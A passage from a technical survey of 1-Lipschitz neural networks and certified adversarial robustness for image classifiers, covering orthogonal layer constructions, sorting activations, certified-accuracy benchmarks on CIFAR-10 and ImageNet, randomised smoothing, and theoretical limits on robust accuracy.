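For example, let A have the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). The exponential map gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29°. The Cayley map gives the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53° in the opposite direction, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Both matrices preserve length exactly because they are rotations.

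The Cayley map requires inverting a matrix, and the exponential series has to be truncated. Truncating it after A²/2 in the example gives a matrix that stretches every vector by 0.8%. If the entries of A were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the stretch would be 50%.

The block reflector of Lai and colleagues needs no series and only a small inverse:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The layer reverses the directions spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. V has fewer columns than rows, which keeps the matrix VᵀV small. A single such layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but in the reported experiments, networks of these layers did about as well as networks with other orthogonal layers.

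### Almost-orthogonal rescaling

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, need neither an inverse nor an iteration. They start from any matrix P and divide column i by the square root of

Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij,

the sum of the absolute dot products of column i with every column, including itself. The resulting matrix W never has a spectral norm above 1.

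To prove this, let v be any vector and let w_i be v_i divided by the same square root. The squared length of Wv is the sum of (PᵀP)_ij w_i w_j over all pairs. Since 2|w_i w_j| is at most w_i² + w_j², this is at most the sum over i of w_i² times the i-th sum of absolute dot products. That bound equals the squared length of v, because w_i² is v_i² divided by the i-th sum.

Suppose the columns of P are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first column's dot products with the two columns are 1 and 1, and the second's are 1 and 2, so the method divides the first column by √2 and the second by √3. The resulting matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41. Dividing P by its spectral norm instead would give 1 and 0.38. In both cases the layer shrinks one direction by more than half, which tends to reduce the margin.

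If the columns are perpendicular, the rescaled matrix preserves all lengths. Training lowers the loss by enlarging margins, so it tends to make the columns nearly perpendicular even without an explicit penalty. Prach and Lampert therefore call the layers almost orthogonal (AOL for short). Rescaling the weights only after training would not have this benefit, because in a ReLU network it would shrink the margin and the Lipschitz bound by the same factor.

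### What convolutions add

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the kernel, across its input. An orthogonal kernel matrix doesn't make the layer orthogonal, because neighbouring windows overlap. With a kernel of width 3 on a one-dimensional signal, each input value appears in three windows, so Cisse and colleagues divide the output by √3.

This factor is necessary for some kernels but not for others. Without it, an averaging kernel whose three equal weights form a vector of length 1 would stretch a constant signal by a factor of √3. The kernel (0, 1, 0) copies its input, so dividing by √3 needlessly shrinks every signal to 58% of its size, and ten such layers would shrink the margin by a factor of 243.

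The convolutional version of AOL adapts its rescaling to the kernel. It slides the kernel over itself, adds up the absolute values of the overlaps, and divides the kernel by the square root of the sum. For (0, 1, 0) the sum is 1, so the kernel doesn't change. For (1, 1, 1) the overlaps are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 9, so the method divides by 3, exactly the Lipschitz constant of the convolution. The amount of computation depends on the kernel size, not the image size.

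Making a convolution exactly orthogonal takes more work. A Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, and the layer can make each matrix orthogonal with the Cayley map or the block reflector. Converting these matrices back into an ordinary kernel would make the kernel as large as the image, so the layer computes in frequency space and needs two Fourier transforms for every input, even after training.

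Skew Orthogonal Convolutions (SOC, 2021) apply the exponential series to the convolution itself, which requires several convolutions per layer. LOT (2022) approximates the inverse square root of a matrix with Newton's method. Lai and colleagues warn that such approximations can break the Lipschitz limit. In their tests, LOT produced a non-orthogonal layer when training started from the usual random weights instead of the identity, even with 64-bit arithmetic.

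### Orthogonal updates in the optimiser

The third place for the constraint is the optimiser. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with orthogonal matrices and update them in a way that keeps them orthogonal:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix W.
2. Remove the part that would break orthogonality. What remains corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix A.
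3. Multiply W by exp(A), scaled by the learning rate. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

The exponential is much easier to approximate here than inside a layer, because each update is small. For a rotation by a radians, stopping the series after A²/2 causes an error of about a⁴/8, which is 0.8% at 0.5 radians and one part in ten million at 0.03. LipNeXt stops after the second, third or fourth power of A, depending on the size of A, and computes the full exponential only for large updates.

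The small errors still accumulate, so after each pass through the data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. On CIFAR-10, leaving out this correction lowered certified robust accuracy from 73.2% to 72.3% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Between its orthogonal matrices, it shifts some channels one pixel up, down, left or right, which only reorders the numbers and so preserves length. Without these shifts, the network could not combine information from different places in the image, and its certified robust accuracy fell to 53.6%. Shifting all channels instead of a quarter gave 67.4%.

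Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that is false as stated but holds for kernels at most half as wide as the image. According to the theorem, a single-channel convolution on an image whose edges wrap around preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, either 1 or −1. However, on a ring of three pixels, the weights −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 also preserve length. The narrower kernels rule out such exceptions. To preserve length, the products of overlapping weights must sum to zero for every shifted copy of the kernel. If a narrow kernel has two or more non-zero weights, some shift makes only the outermost two overlap, and their product is not zero.

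LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that the certificate then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process. This matters if the network also runs in such a format, because Murray showed that a certifier assuming exact arithmetic can issue false certificates.

### ReLU, sorting and what the networks can represent

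Orthogonal matrices preserve length, but a ReLU between them sets part of the gradient to zero. If this removes half of the squared length at each layer, only 3% of the gradient's length remains after ten layers, and the certified radii are far too small.

*Sorting activations* avoid the loss because they only change the order of a layer's outputs, which preserves the length of the gradient. The simplest, MaxMin, takes the outputs in pairs and puts the larger number first. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) extends this to larger groups and calls the general version GroupSort.

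For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Each weight vector has norm √2, and scaling both to norm 1 turns the output into |x|/2. With MaxMin, the first layer can compute x/√2 and −x/√2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, and the second layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2, which gives |x| with both layers at norm 1.

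The choice of activation affects which functions a network can fit. LipNeXt applies the absolute value to three quarters of its channels. This is closely related to MaxMin, which is the same as rotating a pair of numbers by 45°, taking the absolute value of one, and rotating back. Replacing the absolute values with MaxMin lowered certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a point. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes another alternative to MaxMin and observes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting their training data than generalising from it.

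*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that norm-constrained networks with GroupSort can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The proof shows that the networks can form the maximum and minimum of any two functions they represent, and can match any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take at two points. Brau and colleagues note that the result uses the infinity-norm and does not carry over immediately to the Euclidean norm. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) shows that GroupSort can also reproduce the ReLU, because sorting x together with 0 puts ReLU(x) first.

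For a while these results suggested that the ReLU was unsuitable for 1-Lipschitz networks. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, show that it is enough to add a residual connection. Their layers compute

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖².

The Jacobian of this layer is I − τWᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With τ at its maximum, a unit that is on can reverse a direction instead of deleting it. For two inputs, W = (−1, 1)/√2 and τ = 2, the layer outputs the larger number followed by the smaller one, so a residual ReLU layer can compute MaxMin exactly.

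The rest of the proof builds on this. Every piecewise linear function can be written as a maximum of minimums of linear functions, and if the function is 1-Lipschitz, the linear functions can all have slopes of at most 1. The network computes the maximums and minimums one pair at a time. Piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on a compact set (one that is bounded and includes its edges).

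Murari and colleagues prove two versions of their approximation theorem. The first does not limit the norm of the first linear map and assumes that the network as a whole is 1-Lipschitz. Residual networks used in practice limit that map to norm 1, and the theorem does not show that they can still approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. The second version sets explicit limits on every layer and needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs, but it may need arbitrarily many layers. Both versions cover networks with a single output, which is enough for two classes. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove only that a larger family of networks is sufficient, and some networks in that family are not 1-Lipschitz.

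### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

The next table shows CIFAR-10 results that Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues collected or measured. All radii are Euclidean. CPL uses the residual layer just described, and SLL combines that layer with a rescaling like AOL's. LiResNet uses a penalty to keep the norms of its layers small, and BRONet replaces the main layers of LiResNet with block reflectors. A diffusion model generated the extra images.

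| Network and year of result | Parameters | Extra images | Accuracy, no attack | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | none | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC, 2022 | 27 million | none | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| LOT, 2022 | 18 million | none | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| CPL, 2022 | 236 million | none | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| AOL, 2022 | 136 million | none | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
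| SLL, 2023 | 236 million | none | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet, 2024 | 83 million | none | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | none | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | none | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | none | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 4 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

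Certified robust accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 12 points in five years without extra images. Adding generated images alone improved BRONet by almost 8 points. At 108/255, AOL is still the best network trained without generated images, and the larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because certified accuracy stops improving as the network grows unless the training data grows too.

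The kind of layer accounts for little of the progress. Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds in the main part of the same network, with the same loss and the same generated images. At a radius of 36/255, certified robust accuracy ranged from 76.4% for LOT, which was limited by memory to two such layers instead of twelve, to 78.3% for block reflectors. Layers with only a penalty on their norms reached 78.1%. On ImageNet, switching from penalised layers to block reflectors added half a percentage point.

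The ImageNet results also use Euclidean certificates.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Accuracy, no attack | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2024 | 98 million | none | 47.3% | 35.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | none | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 billion | none | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | none | 57.0% | 41.2% |

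Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 3 percentage points over earlier work, which is correct for networks trained without extra images. Their gain over BRONet trained on generated images is half a point, with a network that has more than twenty times as many parameters as BRONet. At the much larger radius of 1, the bigger LipNeXt certified 22.4% of the images, 8 points more than a LiResNet with 51 million parameters.

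LipNeXt's clearest advantage is speed. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, while a BRONet with 86 million took 10.5 minutes. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current hardware handles poorly at low precision, while LipNeXt mostly multiplies ordinary matrices. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

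### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, also produces a Lipschitz bound but puts no constraint on the network. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the network chooses the winning class A under this noise, and p_B the same for the runner-up B. Brau and colleagues explain the certificate by converting each probability to a number of standard deviations with the function Ψ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. The converted probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the network is. The gap between two of them can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, which gives

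certified radius = (σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

The exact probabilities are unknown, so smoothing estimates them from a sample. Suppose 10,000 noisy copies of an image all produce class A. At 99.9% confidence, this shows only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which certifies a radius of 1.6. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to 1.9. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a single run, and its certificate is certain in exact arithmetic. Hu and colleagues report that most tests of smoothing have used 1,000 images or fewer because of the computation required, and that typically up to 0.1% of the certificates may be false.

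Smoothing has the advantage of working with any classifier, including transformers. Building a Lipschitz bound into a transformer is much harder.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, such as patches of an image, and represents each as a list of numbers. Its *attention* layers replace each token with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights depend on the dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the numbers being averaged.

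Suppose three tokens consist of one number each, 0, c and −c, and all the learned weights are 1. The first token has a dot product of 0 with every token, so all three get equal weight and its output is 0. If the first token increases slightly, weight moves from −c to c, and its output rises at a rate of 1/3 + 2c²/3.

| c | Slope of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

No single constant works for every c. If the input size is bounded, a constant exists, but it grows with the square of the bound. Standard transformers rescale their tokens in normalisation layers, but this doesn't solve the problem. Brau and colleagues point out that the slope of such a layer grows without limit as the numbers within a token get closer in value.

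Researchers have replaced the dot product in attention with a negative squared distance or with the cosine of the angle between tokens. The squared distance gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with the number of tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these changes more useful for stabilising training than for certifying robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer with a gradient penalty that resisted strong attacks on ImageNet, but it has no certified radius.

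Another option is to keep the overall design of a transformer but replace the attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) uses parameter-free, 1-Lipschitz shifts instead, and LipNeXt uses a similar idea. The conclusion of *LipShiFT* calls its AutoAttack scores certified, but an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness.

### Distance networks for the infinity-norm

All the certificates in the tables are Euclidean, so they guarantee little in the infinity-norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 is too small to change every value by even one grey level.

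Distance networks obtain infinity-norm certificates from a different kind of neuron. Instead of a weighted sum, each neuron computes

‖x − w‖ + b in the infinity-norm,

the largest gap between any coordinate of the input x and the same coordinate of the weights w, plus a constant b. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to w by at most as much, so every layer is 1-Lipschitz without any constraint on the weights. As for any network that is 1-Lipschitz in the infinity-norm, the certified radius is half the margin.

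L-infinity distance nets are hard to train because the gradient of the distance is zero in every coordinate except the one with the largest gap. Earlier work therefore began training with a p-norm for a small p, such as 8, and gradually increased p. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, found that this breaks the Lipschitz bound of 1 early in training. For a six-layer network with p = 8, the bound is about 568, so a large margin at that stage does not mean that the boundary is far away.

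The earlier training used a hinge loss with a target margin of 80/255, although a margin of 16/255 is enough to certify a radius of 8/255. Only 1.62% of the training images reached the target. For the rest, the hinge loss is linear in the margin, so training maximised the average margin regardless of the radius.

Zhang and colleagues instead start with a rescaled cross-entropy, which works whatever the Lipschitz constant is. As p grows, they shift to a hinge loss that focuses on correctly classified images. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified robust accuracy at an infinity-norm radius of 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06% with the same kind of network.

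They also prove that these networks can do much better on a fixed set of images. If images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a two-layer distance network with one hidden neuron per image certifies all of them at radius r. Each hidden neuron measures the distance to one stored image, and the score of each class is minus the distance to the nearest stored image of that class. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times 8/255. The theorem covers only the stored images, and a classifier that compares images pixel by pixel may still misclassify many new photographs.

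## How much accuracy does a small Lipschitz constant cost?

On CIFAR-10, the most accurate LipNeXt trained without extra images classified 85.0% of the test images correctly, about ten percentage points less than Finlay and Oberman's ordinary network. This gap may be unavoidable, or it may come from the networks, loss functions and datasets that researchers use.

### The constant and the loss

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself reduce accuracy. *Pay attention to your loss* points out that dividing all the scores of an L-Lipschitz network by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions or boundary distances. As an extreme test, the paper reports training a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which a network can only memorise.

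A small Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy when the training loss also favours large margins. If an input lies 0.2 from the boundary, a 1-Lipschitz score is at most 0.2. At temperature t = 1, the logistic loss is then at least 0.60, not much better than the 0.69 for a score of zero, even though the input is classified correctly. At t = 0.02, a score of 0.2 gives a loss close to zero.

At a high temperature the loss is nearly a straight line, and minimising it means maximising the average margin, where misclassified inputs have negative margins. This can favour a less accurate classifier. Suppose class B has 60% of its inputs at 0 and 40% at 2, while class A has 40% at 1 and 60% at 3, and the classes are equally common. A 1-Lipschitz score that alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 at the four points classifies everything correctly with an average margin of 0.5. The score x − 0.5 misclassifies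 the inputs at 2, a fifth of the total, but has an average margin of 0.7. *Pay attention to your loss* proves that for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, every score with the largest average margin has an error rate close to 50%.

The paper therefore attributes part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the usual setting, t = 1 (the paper's own parameter τ is 1/t). With a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and other loss parameters gave more robustness but less accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) likewise built one architecture that reached either 93.2% accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, depending on the loss.

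### How far apart are the classes?

A classifier can be both accurate and robust only if the classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in the infinity-norm for four image collections, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance / attack radius |
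|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The distances are between training images, and the smallest distances from test images to training images of another class are slightly larger. The SVHN figure leaves out three faulty images, and Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy images that break the pattern.

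If two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier with perfect accuracy and a boundary distance of at least r at every input exists. Yang and colleagues construct it from the score

f(x) = (distance from x to class B − distance from x to class A) / 2r.

When x moves, each distance changes by at most the length of the move, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At an input of class A, the distance to A is zero and the distance to B is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1 and the certified radius is at least r. Suppose A is the interval from 0 to 1 and B the interval from 3 to 4, so r = 1 and the boundary is at 2. The input 1 has a score of 1 and a certified radius of 1, which is its true distance to the boundary. The input 0 has a certified radius of only 1.5, although its true distance is 2. The signed distance function of the same boundary certifies the full distance at both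 inputs.

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) became known for the opposite view, but it contains a similar theorem. Huster et al. found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class, so a suitable Lipschitz classifier could certify these images at a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the usual 36/255.

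Yang and colleagues conclude that image classification does not inherently require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier described data for which no accurate classifier is robust, but their result requires an attack radius of at least the distance between the two class means.

The measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because a finite set of images is sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the images were random noise with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and the class depended only on whether the first value exceeded 0.5. The two classes would touch, but among 50,000 such images, almost certainly no two from different classes would be within an infinity-norm distance of 0.9. Photographs are far more alike than random noise, so the effect on them is smaller. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the true classes may be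 closer than their samples, but argue that such close pairs are too rare to affect test accuracy.

### Functions that bounded networks cannot represent

A particular kind of network may be unable to represent a robust classifier even if one exists. Huster and colleagues show this for ReLU networks whose Lipschitz bound is the product of the layer norms. They measure how much a function of one variable bends by adding the sizes of all the changes in its slope to the absolute slopes at both ends. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the ends contribute 1 each, for a total of 4. They prove that this total is at most 2k for a network with a product bound of k in the infinity norm. A network that computes |x| must therefore have a product bound of at least 2, although the true Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1.

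More corners make this worse. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and m corners has a total of 2m + 2, so the product bound is at least m + 1. With nine corners, the certified radius is at most a tenth of what the true constant would give. Huster and colleagues extend the result to the Euclidean norm using an inequality between matrix norms that does not hold for all matrices.

They saw a similar limit when they trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST. A stronger penalty on the product of norms lowered accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the certified radii, on training images as well as test images. The combination of the ReLU and a loose bound causes this, and sorting activations and residual layers avoid it for the function |x|.

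The limit is stricter for the infinity-norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) considers networks in which each neuron's absolute weights sum to at most 1 and the activation acts on one number at a time. Suppose there are d inputs, each 0 or 1, and the class is "yes" if at least one of them is 1. A linear neuron divides a total weight of at most 1 among the d inputs, so changing the input with the smallest weight from 0 to 1 raises the score by at most 1/d. The boundary has to lie within that gap, and placing it in the middle leaves a radius of at most 1/(2d) on each side.

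Zhang and colleagues prove that extra layers do not help, whatever 1-Lipschitz activation the network uses. But the largest input is also 1-Lipschitz in this norm. It equals 0 for "no" and at least 1 for "yes", so a boundary at 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.5. With 784 inputs, the standard network's certified radius is at most 0.0006, about a sixth of a grey level. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit on datasets for every non-constant rule that depends only on how many inputs are 1.

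Networks must compare their inputs with each other to escape this limit. A two-layer distance network can represent every such rule. MaxMin compares only two numbers at a time, so a MaxMin network needs depth proportional to d for some rules. Zhang and colleagues combine both ideas in SortNet, which sorts a neuron's inputs by size and gives the larger ones more weight. They report better certified robustness in the infinity-norm than earlier Lipschitz networks.

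### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argue that robustness has a price in the size of the network. Consider a network with p parameters and n training points with d coordinates each. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and part of each label is noise with average variance σ². If the network's mean squared error on the training points is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

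Lipschitz constant ≥ about (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels usually takes only about n parameters, but with that few the Lipschitz constant grows like √d. To keep it constant, the network needs about nd parameters.

The theorem assumes that the labels are noisy, that the weights are not extremely large, and that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, meaning that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at most inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The proof starts with one fixed function of Lipschitz constant L, which is nearly constant and so matches n random labels with a probability of only about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², and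 solving for L gives the law.

For data of this kind, nd parameters are also enough. One can place a bump on each training point, as a kernel machine does, using d + 1 numbers per point.

The law therefore implies that a small network cannot fit noisy labels smoothly, but not that robust classifiers are inaccurate. It does not apply to a network whose training stops once its error reaches the noise level, and without noise a smooth function may fit the data perfectly.

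Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with an experiment in which adversarial training on MNIST began to work at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters if the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150 rather than 784. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion, more than even the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt has. They call these estimates highly speculative because the effective dimension and the noise are guesses. The experiment also measured infinity-norm robustness on test images, while the law concerns the Euclidean norm and training error.

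*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the original law's condition on the inputs, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates that law with explicit constants. These constants make the law hard to apply to real datasets. The restated theorem requires nε² to be at least 4,096 × log(16/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. If labels are 1 or −1 and 2% are wrong, σ² is 0.078, which is also the largest value allowed for ε. With δ = 0.05, the theorem then needs about 3.8 million images, but MNIST has 60,000 for training. Better constants may be possible, but for now the law describes how size, dimension and robustness scale and doesn't give a reliable number of parameters.

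### Why existence does not make a classifier learnable

The score constructed by Yang and colleagues uses the distance to every possible member of a class, but a training set contains only a sample of them. With the sample alone, the construction gives a new image the label of its nearest training image. In the measurements, no test image was very close to a training image of another class, but its nearest training image could still belong to another class. Huster and colleagues say that their similar function would probably generalise poorly.

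Prach and Lampert prove that learning a robust classifier can take exponentially more data than learning an accurate one. In their example, each of the first d − 1 coordinates is 1 or −1, and a fixed random rule assigns one of two classes to every combination. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign indicates the class. A classifier that uses only that sign is always right, but an attacker can erase the coordinate with a tiny change. A classifier that applies the rule to the other coordinates is also always right, and it withstands any change smaller than 1.

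However, a training algorithm has to see nearly every combination to learn the rule. With 23 coordinates there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training points cover at most 1.2% of them. The algorithm can only guess for the others, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all rules, is at most 50.6%. A gap can also occur with less extreme data. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) finds that the number of examples needed to learn the most robust linear classifier grows with the dimension, while a merely accurate one is easier to learn.

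Some general guarantees also show that enough data will suffice, but they require impossibly large amounts of it. *Pay attention to your loss* proves that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin are learnable however large the network is, and concludes that network size then brings no risk of overfitting. But the number of examples this guarantee requires depends on the complexity of the classifiers, and the paper's bounds on that complexity grow exponentially with the input dimension. For CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional images, halving the margin multiplies these bounds by 2^3072, a number with 925 digits.

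CIFAR-10 partly resembles the artificial example. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in image space by how much the images vary along them. Removing the top 512 directions left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. A robust classifier cannot use such faint patterns, because small changes to the image can erase them. Prach and Lampert then combined the 16 strongest directions with the faint ones and left out everything in between. On these images, ordinary training reached 86% test accuracy, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

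Experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that generalisation is the problem. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under a ten-step attack at an infinity-norm radius of 0.031, about 8/255. The last column is a search-based estimate of the average local Lipschitz constant at test images.

| Training | Test accuracy, no attack | Attacked training images | Attacked test images | Local Lipschitz estimate |
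|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

On the training images, adversarial training achieves most of the robustness that the theory predicts, but half of that robustness is lost on new images. Dropout narrows this gap. On SVHN, an easier dataset, one method with dropout reached 95.2% accuracy without attack, only 1.5 points below ordinary training. The gradient penalty and adversarial training produced similar Lipschitz estimates, but adversarial training led to twice as many test images being classified correctly under attack. A small Lipschitz constant therefore isn't enough for robustness unless the margin is also large enough.

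Certified training can overfit in the same way. In 2018, Huster and colleagues found that their certificates were about as weak on training images as on test images, so they called for more expressive networks. With newer layers, Prach and Lampert certified almost all CIFAR-10 training images at a Euclidean radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Network size therefore does not currently limit certified accuracy on this dataset, although a much larger training set might need a larger network.

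### More training data

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with the same total computation for each. Every doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 by about five percentage points. More computation with the same data helped much less. After long training, a convolutional network and a fully connected one did about equally well, so the built-in assumptions about images that help ordinary networks seem to matter little for 1-Lipschitz networks.

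The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high, the curve flattens. Prach and Lampert report that the scaling extends to generated images. However, the four million images added for BRONet amount to more than six doublings of the 50,000 originals. At five points per doubling, BRONet would have gained over 30 points, but it gained less than eight. Brau and colleagues also put the gain from generated images at up to eight points, and they doubt that such gains can continue indefinitely. A generator trained on the same photographs may add little new information about the classes.

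Extra images and a network twice as large also raised LipNeXt's accuracy on unattacked images to 92.7%, so most of the ten-point loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable at this small radius.

### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

Accuracy under attack is often higher than certified accuracy, but the two are comparable only at the same norm and radius. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack in the infinity-norm, at the usual radius of 8/255. LipNeXt's certified 81.7% is not comparable, because it covers only changes of Euclidean length up to 36/255. The distance networks of 2021 had a certified robust accuracy of 40.06% at the same norm and radius as the AutoAttack test.

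This gap of 34 points has three possible sources:

- The attack may be too weak, so that the true robust accuracy of the attacked network is below 74%.
- The certified network may really be less robust than the attacked one.
- The certificate may be loose, so that the true robust accuracy of the certified network is above 40%.

Nobody can compute the true robust accuracy of networks this large, so nobody knows how much each source contributes. The second probably matters a great deal, because according to Brau and colleagues the attacked network was trained on 300 million generated images, while the distance networks had only the original dataset.

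Attacking and certifying the same network removes the second source. The gap is then only eight points for the CIFAR-10 network of Fazlyab and colleagues, and part of it may come from a weak attack rather than a loose certificate. The estimate for GloRo also suggests that a perfect bound on the global constant would recover only a few points for networks trained against their own certificate. Bounds for networks with ordinary adversarial training are much looser.

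Perfect robust accuracy may not be the right target. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Brau and colleagues report that reaching this level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations in training, roughly a billion times as many as the 74% network used. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of these images no longer matched their original labels, so the distances between images in a dataset overstate the radius within which a classifier should keep its decision constant. The nearest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, but a change of 0.031 can make an image's label wrong.
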